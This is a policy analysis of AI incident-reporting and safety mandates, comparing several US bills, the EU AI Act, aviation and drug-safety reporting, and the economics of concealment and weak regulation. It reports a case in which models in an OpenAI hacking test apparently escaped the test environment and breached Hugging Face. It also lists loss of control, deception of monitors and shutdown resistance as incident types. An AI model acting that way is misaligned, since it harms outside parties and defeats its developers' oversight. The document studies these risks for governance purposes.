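0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%

of the incidents. Perfect obedience to the reporting duty would raise the figure only to 40%. Monitoring that caught 90% of incidents would raise it to about 65%, even if the developer still withheld one in ten.

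A deadline that runs from discovery may also discourage developers from looking for incidents, much as a duty to publish test results may discourage testing. SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while the FRONTIER Act's runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The FRONTIER Act's standard stops a developer from delaying until its lawyers are certain, but a developer could still avoid learning the relevant facts by keeping no logs. US health-privacy rules go further and treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence, and an AI law could do the same.

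The law could also require monitoring directly. Lehane argues that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or set boundaries, and that this monitoring must be tied to clear disclosure requirements. He writes that OpenAI has begun monitoring everything its Astra model does in a task, including its written reasoning. SB 53 addresses monitoring indirectly by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. The EU code of practice asks signatories to also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers.

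Regulators would need a way to judge whether the monitoring works. An auditor could stage a harmless escape and time how long the developer took to notice, much as companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. This would work only for models on the developer's own servers, where the Hugging Face attack began.

### What counts as an incident

The definitions differ most over whether somebody must already have suffered harm. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

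- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

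If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would apparently have nothing to report under this definition. This is a serious gap, because a warning is most useful before the thief uses the model. Anthropic's framework closes the gap by counting the theft of weights as an incident whether or not it has injured anyone, but is otherwise similar to California's list. New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

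The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for loss of control as well as for stolen weights. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the Act's four types of incident require no harm, and that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. But the bill does not define loss of control, which could mean anything from a model copying itself to another company's servers to a model ignoring an instruction.

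Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is the broadest. It covers attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or resist shutdown, as well as attempted thefts of weights that had a credible chance of success. It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to speed up the development of a biological weapon, so a developer might have to report a bad test result as an incident. The Commerce Department would first decide which models and developers the law covers.

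The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice gives its signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other serious harm.

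The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists incidents including interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An event counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

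### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The testing exclusion matters because the breach began in a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reaches the same conclusion. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill on July 23, but the draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

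A lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could still claim the exclusion. A clearer rule would exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

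Some exclusion for behaviour in tests is necessary. Developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every case would overwhelm the regulator and give developers a reason to test less. Moran's bill exempts behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but presumably not an attack on a real company. The bill's clause on cyber capabilities has no testing exclusion.

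The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face breach, assuming every instrument was in force and covered the models. It then applies them to a hypothetical variation in which a released model doing ordinary work for a customer breaks into another company's systems on its own initiative, without injuring anyone.

| Instrument | Deadline | Hugging Face breach | Same breach during ordinary work |
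|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the models deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk | Same condition |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Possibly, if the harm was serious enough | Possibly, if the harm was serious enough |
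| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Very probably | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Probably not | Yes, as a loss-of-control scenario |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, as loss of control | Probably, as loss of control |
| Anthropic's framework | 15 days | As in California | As in California |

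California's law, the only American one on the list in force in July, may not have required a report of the year's best-known AI incident. Its definition would clearly have covered the breach if someone had been hurt. Developers can also report voluntarily, and so can members of the public, but the state does not have to review reports from the public.

### Why near misses are different

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, so they reveal more about how safeguards fail, but they are also easy to hide.

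Let *L* be what a report costs the developer in embarrassment and legal exposure, *q* the chance that others find out anyway, and *P* the penalty for concealment. Reporting costs *L*. Silence costs *q* × (*L* + *P*) on average, assuming that a developer whose secret comes out also suffers the embarrassment. It therefore pays to report only if

*P* > *L* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The next table shows the penalty needed when a report costs the developer $10 million.

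| Chance that others find out | Penalty needed to make reporting pay |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 million |
| 30% | $23 million |
| 2% | $490 million |

SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be enough to deter concealment only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%. The federal bills count each day of a violation separately, so at the $2 million a day in Moran's bill, the maximum would reach $490 million after 245 days of concealment. The cheaper solution is to reduce *L*, the cost of reporting. If confidentiality and protection from penalties cut it to $100,000, a penalty of $4.9 million would be enough even at a 2% chance of discovery.

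### What aviation does

US aviation largely follows this logic. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident and file a written report within ten days. A crash leaves wreckage and witnesses, so an airline could hardly conceal it.

Most aviation near misses are reported to a voluntary system, which grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

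The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

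The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but not how common near misses are, because nobody knows how many go unreported. US rules also require airlines to report certain near misses, such as when an aircraft on a runway has to take immediate action to avoid a collision.

Denmark combined the two approaches in 2001, when it required aviation staff to report incidents but made the reports confidential and largely free from penalty. Reports in air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because both changes happened at once, it is impossible to say how much the duty to report contributed, but it evidently did not stop people from reporting once they had protection.

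### What drug safety adds

US drug manufacturers must report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning about it. Doctors can choose whether to report most side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In general practice, the unreported share was lower for serious side effects, but still about 80%.

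Manufacturers do much better, though the measure here is whether they report on time. In 2015, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million manufacturer reports to the US Food and Drug Administration and found that roughly a tenth had missed the 15-day deadline. Delays were more common when the patient had died, presumably because companies least wanted to report those cases.

The gap between 6% and 90% does not measure the effect of compulsion, because the 6% is a share of the side effects that patients suffered, while the 90% is a share of the reports that manufacturers eventually filed. A manufacturer cannot report what no doctor or patient has told it. Putting the duty on doctors is not enough either. Swedish law obliged them to report serious reactions, yet a 2004 study by Bäckström and colleagues found that they had failed to report 86% of those in the hospital records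 it examined. Busy doctors often do not recognise a side effect or are not sure that the drug caused it, and the authorities rarely find out about unreported cases.

Like a drug manufacturer, a frontier developer is large, easy to identify and possible to inspect. It also knows more than a manufacturer about what happens after release, at least when its models run on its own servers. An AI near miss can leave a detailed log that an auditor could find later. Mandatory reporting should therefore work better for near misses at AI developers than for cockpit mistakes that only two pilots noticed.

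Moran's bill would require developers to report some near misses. A developer would have to report an event that was reasonably likely to cause a serious danger and was prevented from doing so only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill. This limit reduces the number of reports but excludes some useful ones. If an agent got past three of a developer's barriers and the fourth stopped it, this clause would not apply, although other developers would want to know how the first three failed. A different clause, on attempts to get around safeguards, might still cover the event.

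Engineers will also notice problems that fit no legal definition, such as an alert that colleagues habitually ignore. These are more like the problems pilots report to NASA, and a voluntary channel suits them better. A law could require companies to join such a channel but let workers decide what to report, as a proposed rail bill would. The bill would require Amtrak and all the largest freight railroads to join a confidential system for reporting close calls, according to *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026).

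### Protection from penalty

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. After cyberattacks, some lawyers already tell investigators not to write a final report, and a duty to report incidents could lead AI developers' lawyers to give the same advice.

Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty itself and for dealing with a risk to public safety or national security. A victim could still sue using information from another source.

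This protection is broader than the one pilots receive, because it covers actual accidents. If a report revealed that a developer had switched off its monitoring to save money, the Commerce Department could not fine the developer on the basis of the report. It could perhaps order the developer to restore the monitoring under the public-safety exception, depending on how courts read that exception. Because the report would be secret, a victim might not learn that a model had attacked it, and the right to sue would then be of little use. A separate duty to notify victims would solve much of this problem.

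The protection may also fail to reassure the lawyers. It covers supporting documents only if the developer created them solely to prepare or submit the report. An engineering team's account of what failed has another purpose, so a plaintiff could still demand it. That limit is probably right, because broader protection would let a developer hide almost any document by attaching it to a report, but it gives engineers a reason to write less down.

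The AI Kill Switch Act would create a more modest incentive by requiring officials to consider, when setting a penalty, whether the company disclosed its violation voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, and those who do could sue developers that break its transparency and reporting rules. The Under Secretary who receives the reports would also write the rules for developers' frameworks, an arrangement closer to the FAA's original programme than to NASA's.

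### Confidentiality

A report on a failed safeguard could help an attacker, and a government database of such reports would be an attractive target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept security information from chemical plants, though the agency found no sign that they had taken any data. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the same agency handle AI incident reports. Moran's bill would make leaks more likely by having Commerce inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each incident, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or ongoing.

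Developers could reduce the danger of exposing sensitive information by leaving technical details out of the first report and letting officials inspect them on the company's premises. California at first requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The reporting section of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. The state may share them with the federal government or other agencies, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

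Rivals and independent researchers cannot learn from incident reports that are kept secret. From January 2027, California's emergency-services office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. The FRONTIER Act would start a similar report a year later. NASA can publish a detailed account of an unnamed pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description detailed enough to be useful would often identify the company.

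After an aviation accident, the NTSB publishes a full account that names the airline, but US law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Legal protection therefore doesn't require the secrecy that Moran's bill attaches to it. The NTSB's method seems better for a serious AI accident that the developer has already fixed. Near misses need more confidentiality, because a developer that expects each one to be reported in the press will try to avoid classifying events as near misses.

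### Too many reports

A broad definition of an incident could produce more reports than anyone can read. Moran's bill would count a model's attempt to gain unauthorised access to a tool as an incident. If this happened in one agent session in a million, a developer with ten million sessions a day would have to file ten reports a day, most of them about harmless mistakes. Staff who read hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one.

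Drug regulation avoids some of this by reserving the 15-day deadline for side effects that are both serious and unexpected. Manufacturers report the others in periodic batches. An AI regulator could likewise require an immediate report when a model reaches an outside system, and a quarterly count of the attempts that safeguards stopped. A sudden rise in that count could reveal a problem that no single attempt would. Moran's bill leaves room for such a system by telling Commerce to minimise ambiguity, duplication and undue burden.

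Requiring reports only for disasters would also prevent a flood of reports, but it would defeat the purpose of reporting. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, explains that the reports and preserved records in the AI Kill Switch Act are meant to let people learn from failures. If developers reported only fatal incidents, a regulator would learn very little until people had died.

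### Who should receive the reports

The best recipient of an incident report must be able to understand it and keep it secret. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that the recipient should be independent and have the resources and legal authority to respond. Few agencies have all of these qualities. California's emergency-services office knows how to coordinate disaster response but was not set up to analyse AI models. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies might receive reports in their own fields, such as a biosecurity agency for pathogens and a cybersecurity agency for intrusions. But a developer with 24 hours to report should not have to work out which office to call, so one office could take the initial report and pass it on.

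Developers would also share information about risks, incidents (including near misses) and safeguards with other developers and independent experts, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models. A developer would receive information only if it contributed some, which would stop companies from benefiting from others' candour while hiding their own failures.

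Sharing lessons only with developers that report incidents is sensible for routine lessons, and it gives developers a benefit for joining, which a penalty does not. Withholding urgent warnings in the same way would be dangerous. If one developer found a flaw that let agents escape a widely used test environment, a secretive developer's agents might escape through the same flaw and harm people. The regulator should warn every developer that uses the environment, including those that have never reported anything.

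## What a mandate costs

A market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify a mandate, because the remedy can do more harm than the failure. Suppose a rule on AI testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. If developers spend $60 million following it, and the delay to useful models costs users another $70 million, society ends up $30 million worse off than with no rule. This is government failure, in which public intervention makes the outcome worse than the market failure that prompted it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) points out that a regulation may achieve its social goal and still cost more than the goal is worth.

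The risk of government failure does not justify rejecting every rule, just as market failure does not justify adopting every rule. Asking how a particular duty would go wrong is more useful, because a duty to publish a test result would fail very differently from a duty to wait for a licence.

### Rules that age

To require a precaution, legislators have to describe it, and they usually know less about the technology than the companies they regulate. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a ban on racial data in AI models, meant to prevent discrimination. Under such a ban, a model can still learn to discriminate from data that correlate with race, such as zip codes. The ban may even make such discrimination harder to fix if it stops developers from checking for it.

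A well-chosen test may not stay useful for long either. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of that tier. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

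METR's time-horizon measurements reached their limit even sooner. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR published results from its current set of tasks in January 2026. By May, it was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. If a law passed in January had required safeguards for models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said in May whether the best models were above that threshold.

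The computing threshold in California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. It is 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise SB 1047's threshold as a poor guide to what a model can do. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power on each question. A training threshold doesn't count that power. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

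Even the amount of computing power used to train a model is open to dispute, because training runs often fail partway and restart, and developers use models to generate training data for other models. Two states could count the computing power used for failed runs and generated data differently, so that a model covered in one state is exempt in the other.

An agency could update the numbers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would be enough, because the agency would need expertise that governments lack and because training compute may become an even poorer guide over time. Ageing is mainly a problem for rules that fix a particular test or number, though. A duty to tell a company that a model has broken into its network, for example, will make just as much sense in five years.

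### Meeting the letter of a rule

Developers can come to treat a legal minimum as their target. An engineer who wants to run an extra test, for example, may find it harder to get funding once the lawyers have confirmed that the company complies without it.

Suppose four developers spend 10, 8, 3 and 1 on safety, and a law then requires each to spend at least 5. If the two most careful developers cut back to the minimum, total spending falls from 22 to 20, but the least careful developer now spends five times as much. That could be a good trade if the next serious accident is most likely to happen at that company, but it could be a bad one if the most careful developers also have the most dangerous models.

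The best evidence of box-ticking comes from food safety regulation. In the late 1990s US regulators began requiring meat, poultry and fish processors to identify their production hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44. At 42 plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Government inspectors were always present at these plants, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. The agency responsible for fish processors inspected them once a year. About half the time, the production line its inspectors had picked was not running, so they read the paperwork instead.

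These plants did not meet the letter of the rule, so the figures reflect enforcement as much as the firms' attitude. But they do suggest that companies skimp on the analysis that inspectors cannot judge, which is a worrying precedent for AI safety frameworks. However, Anthropic has kept its voluntary policy alongside the framework it wrote for SB 53, so in its case the legal minimum has not fully replaced voluntary commitments.

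### Who bears the cost

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because an auditor, a lawyer and a team that writes safety reports cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. If they cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25% for a startup that takes in $20 million. The startup may sell itself to a larger company or never try to build a frontier model.

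Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, shows how a rule can favour large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and their technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mainly among suppliers that use personal data. The overall effects had faded by the end of the year but lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

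The study is only partly about fixed costs. Small suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, probably in part because well-known suppliers seemed legally safer. AI customers could do the same. A hospital worried about a new safety law may choose OpenAI over an unknown developer even if both comply.

Thresholds are the usual way to protect small firms. Each kind has a different blind spot.

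| Threshold | What it does well | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Spares companies that could not afford to comply | Misses a rich developer that has not started selling |
| Spending on AI | Covers a developer before it has customers | Misses a dangerous model that someone builds cheaply |
| Computing power used in training | Applies before anyone has tested the model | Ignores better methods and thinking time; covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper |
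| Tested capabilities | Aims at the danger itself | Gives developers a reason not to look for the danger |

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a threshold based on spending. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of such companies to change much more slowly than the technology, and think legislators would find it easier to keep up with. The threshold would also keep a small agency's attention on five to ten American firms.

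At SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the hypothetical $5 million in paperwork is 1% of revenue, which is unlikely to drive any company out of business. But the threshold doesn't shorten delays for companies above it. If a new model would bring in $6 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost its developer about $500 million in revenue, a hundred times the cost of the paperwork. Users would also go without the model for a month. Cost is therefore a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but a rather weak objection to requiring developers to publish results they already have.

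Publication can create security risks, sometimes through the rule itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a foreign government could learn what to steal from a regulation that lists the algorithmic secrets developers must guard. Confidential annexes and redactions reduce the problem, but they also let the developer or the agency hide things that are merely embarrassing.

### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when special interests bend state intervention to their own ends. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know consult experts, many of whom work for the companies. The rules can then end up favouring those who helped to write them, even without bribery.

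Pressure on a regulator can also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools, the healthcare industry and many others. These groups could press a regulator to keep a useful product off the market in the name of safety. Both works rely mostly on theory and evidence from other industries, since no agency has regulated frontier AI long enough to show whose interests it would serve.

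OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for regulation of companies like themselves, which invites suspicion that they want to keep startups from competing. But companies with that aim would presumably ask for rules without thresholds, and OpenAI's Lehane wants mandatory requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and none for startups or small developers. He also argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the largest developers now mostly set their own. Anthropic's plan includes penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, so the largest companies would face the highest penalties.

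This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the capture story, but weaker evidence against a subtler one, because OpenAI's most threatening rivals are not startups. Meta and xAI would be well above any likely threshold, and both have worked less consistently with outside evaluators, so an audit requirement would disrupt them more than it would OpenAI. OpenAI also changed its mind about some of the California bills it endorsed in September. Lehane attributes this to the recent jump in capabilities, but a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to take part when legislators write it.

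For each provision, it is more useful to ask who would pay for it and who could not comply than to ask about motives, which are hard to establish and do not settle whether a rule is good. It would be easy to turn a licence that depends on standards drafted by current licence holders into a barrier to competition, but difficult to do the same with a standard format for publishing test results.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

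A badly placed rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it and nobody has captured the regulator. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using an economic model of two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose AI model and does some safety work on it. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. A safer product earns more, and the two companies share the revenue.

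Without a law, the developer does some safety work because it gets part of the extra revenue that a safer product earns. Suppose a law sets a minimum for the specialist alone, slightly below the safety that the finished product would have had anyway. The developer knows that the specialist must reach the minimum whatever condition the model arrives in, so it can stop its own safety work and leave the specialist to pay for it. The specialist does just enough to comply, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no law.

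In a simple case, each company earns half of the product's final safety level and pays the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case.

| Minimum safety level | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
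| 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum below about 0.375 has no effect, because a developer that stopped its safety work would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum between about 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, but if it binds only the specialist, the developer still shifts most of the work to the specialist. At 0.60, the specialist makes no profit.

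Setting minimums for both companies avoids the problem. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a law. Each wanted the other to do more safety work but could not rely on a promise, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. This explanation does not assume that the companies are trying to harm anyone.

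The effect also occurs with other numbers. In the version of the model that covers only safety, the paper proves that some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire whenever the two companies share the revenue. Simulations that add the product's performance produce the same effect in many cases. But this is theory without data, and it assumes that safer products earn more. If customers pay nothing extra to protect strangers from a pathogen, neither company in the safety-only version does any safety work, so there is none for a weak rule to displace. The warning therefore applies better to harms that customers care about, such as a medical chatbot's mistakes.

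It also applies to laws aimed at businesses that use AI, whereas SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act regulate the developers of the underlying models. In 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required many companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions. The bill also covered developers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan stress the burden on businesses that use AI. On a literal reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite the backfiring model against a weak rule that binds only these businesses. The model offers little support for opposing mandates in general, because its remedy is a stricter rule that also covers the developer.

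### Letting firms write the plan

Management-based regulation requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan. It is meant to let a regulator act without knowing as much as the firm does. Coglianese and Lazer compare it with the more familiar performance and technology standards. A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and works if inspectors can measure the result cheaply. A technology standard prescribes equipment or a method, and works if firms are similar and their technology is stable. If the regulator can neither measure the result nor prescribe what every firm should do, requiring a plan may be the best option left.

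Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, because nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and counting catastrophes would mean waiting for them to happen. It meets the second mainly because methods change so fast. Differences among developers matter less, since the few leading ones build fairly similar systems.

Having so few frontier developers makes it more practical to approve their safety plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer note that advance approval becomes too expensive when thousands of sites need it. US regulators look at a fish processor's plan only when they inspect the processor, while Canadian regulators approve plans beforehand. An AI regulator would have perhaps ten plans to read. Its difficulty would be finding people who could judge them, and independent auditors are already competing for the same few hundred specialists.

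Legislators must also decide whether to require developers to write a safety plan, carry it out, or both. A Massachusetts law made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them carry out the plans. About 80% of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of their planned projects anyway. The law's theory was that planning would reveal changes that saved the factory money. Protecting strangers from a pathogen seldom saves a developer money, so a duty to plan would probably achieve little by itself. Requiring firms to carry out only the plans they choose to write discourages planning, because a firm can avoid the expense by not writing a plan. SB 53 avoids both problems by requiring large developers to write a framework and comply with it.

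Results from other industries are encouraging but uncertain. After the food rules took effect, salmonella in US meat and poultry fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Massachusetts reported that its firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many New England states that had no comparable law. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes.

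Critics object that the approach lets developers write their own rules. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of how companies put AI ethics into practice, recommends that legislators specify the standards themselves, with help from academics, civil society and industry, and attach real penalties. It also warns of legal endogeneity, in which the law comes to mean whatever companies already do to comply with it. If every developer runs the same three easy tests, a court may start to treat those tests as what the law requires.

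Coglianese and Lazer concede much of this. Firms may comply without real effort, and vague criteria make it easier for a friendly inspector to overlook a weak plan. Even a diligent regulator that doesn't know enough to prescribe safeguards may not know enough to recognise a good plan. Very specific criteria would help inspectors but bring back the problem of rules going out of date. A common compromise is to put general duties in the binding rule and the details in guidance that the agency can revise, though firms may come to treat the guidance as binding too.

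The critics' case is strongest where a good standard already exists. For example, the law doesn't need to let each developer decide whether to protect whistleblowers. The case is weaker for tasks such as measuring whether a model can evade human control, because legislators who wrote the test themselves would have few existing standards to draw on.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

The Cato Institute makes a careful argument for the White House Accord. It values the Accord's flexibility, since a promise to maintain strong internal controls can keep its meaning while the technology changes. Outside auditors could find flaws before anyone gets hurt, and because developers choose them without a government licence, the scheme avoids the usual problems of licensing. The promises are public, so the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke them. After an accident,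 the audits would help courts tell recklessness from an honest mistake. In time, judges might treat the Accord as industry custom and hold other developers to it.

Enforcement is the doubtful part, because nobody has tested the agency's powers on a promise of this kind, and developers have kept earlier promises to the White House unevenly. But the argument answers one complaint about voluntary practice, that developers face no consequences for breaking a promise.

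President Trump's reasons are broader. According to AP, he regards the AI industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing". The competition argument is that American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so a mandate that slowed American companies could let a less careful developer take the lead. This is a good reason to worry about a rule that delays developers by months, but a weak objection to requiring an incident report that takes a day to write. The stock market is a poor guide to whether safety practices should be required, because share prices reflect what investors expect to earn and mostly leave out harm to other people.

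The administration does not oppose every AI law. In March 2026 it asked Congress to legislate on matters such as protecting children and keeping electricity prices from surging. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics reply that the industry's leaders have shown they cannot police themselves.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares ways to get developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. The researchers examined seven American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care and interviewed experts. They rate government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance but worst for the burden on industry. Self-regulation gets the opposite ratings, and conditions on federal contracts and an industry-run certification scheme fall in between. The ratings are informed judgments, not measurements,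 and the researchers say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one thinks the models are and how far market incentives already address the danger.

Cato also has reservations about the Accord. A new developer that never signed it would have no obligations under it, at least until a court ruled otherwise. Smaller companies had no say in the agreement but may eventually have to follow what the largest ones agreed, which is close to the regulatory capture people fear. The Accord also doesn't specify what the government may do to a company that violates it. Cato worries that the executive could impose sanctions with little justification, perhaps through export controls, and sees the administration's earlier clash with Anthropic as a sign of how such discretion invites abuse. A statute could at least specify the offence, the penalty and the agency in charge.

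## Which practices meet the criteria

A statute also has to specify which practice it requires, and the case for requiring one practice can be much stronger than the case for another. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the practice protect people who cannot protect themselves by contract?
2. Would developers do too little of it unless forced, and through which failure?
3. Would liability, buyers or enforceable promises be enough?
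4. Can a law specify the practice today, and can someone check compliance?
5. Do the benefits exceed the costs, side effects included?

No legislature, agency or court has adopted this list as its test. Like Circular A-4, it starts with the market failure and then turns to alternatives and costs. It also draws on Shavell's reasons why liability can fall short and on Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for choosing a type of rule.

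Meeting four of the criteria does not make up for failing the fifth. For example, if buyers can already judge and reward a practice, a mandate adds little, however easy it is to enforce. But when compliance is hard to check, a different kind of requirement may still work. If lawmakers cannot specify the right safeguard, they can require developers to document the one they choose or report when it fails.

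The table applies the questions to the four practices at the centre of most current bills.

| Practice | Protects outsiders? | Why developers do too little | Would other pressures suffice? | Can a law specify and check it? | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Harm falls on strangers; bad results are costly | Not for tests with little commercial use | Partly; it can name the risks, but effort is hard to measure | Probably, for a few named risks |
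| Published frameworks and system cards | Indirectly, by informing experts and officials | Buyers pay little for strangers' safety | Partly; disclosure is uneven | Yes for publication, no for the quality of the plan | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Yes | The developer pays for the report and others gain from it | Seldom, since silence reveals little | Yes for clear incidents; near misses need careful definition | Yes, with protection for near misses |
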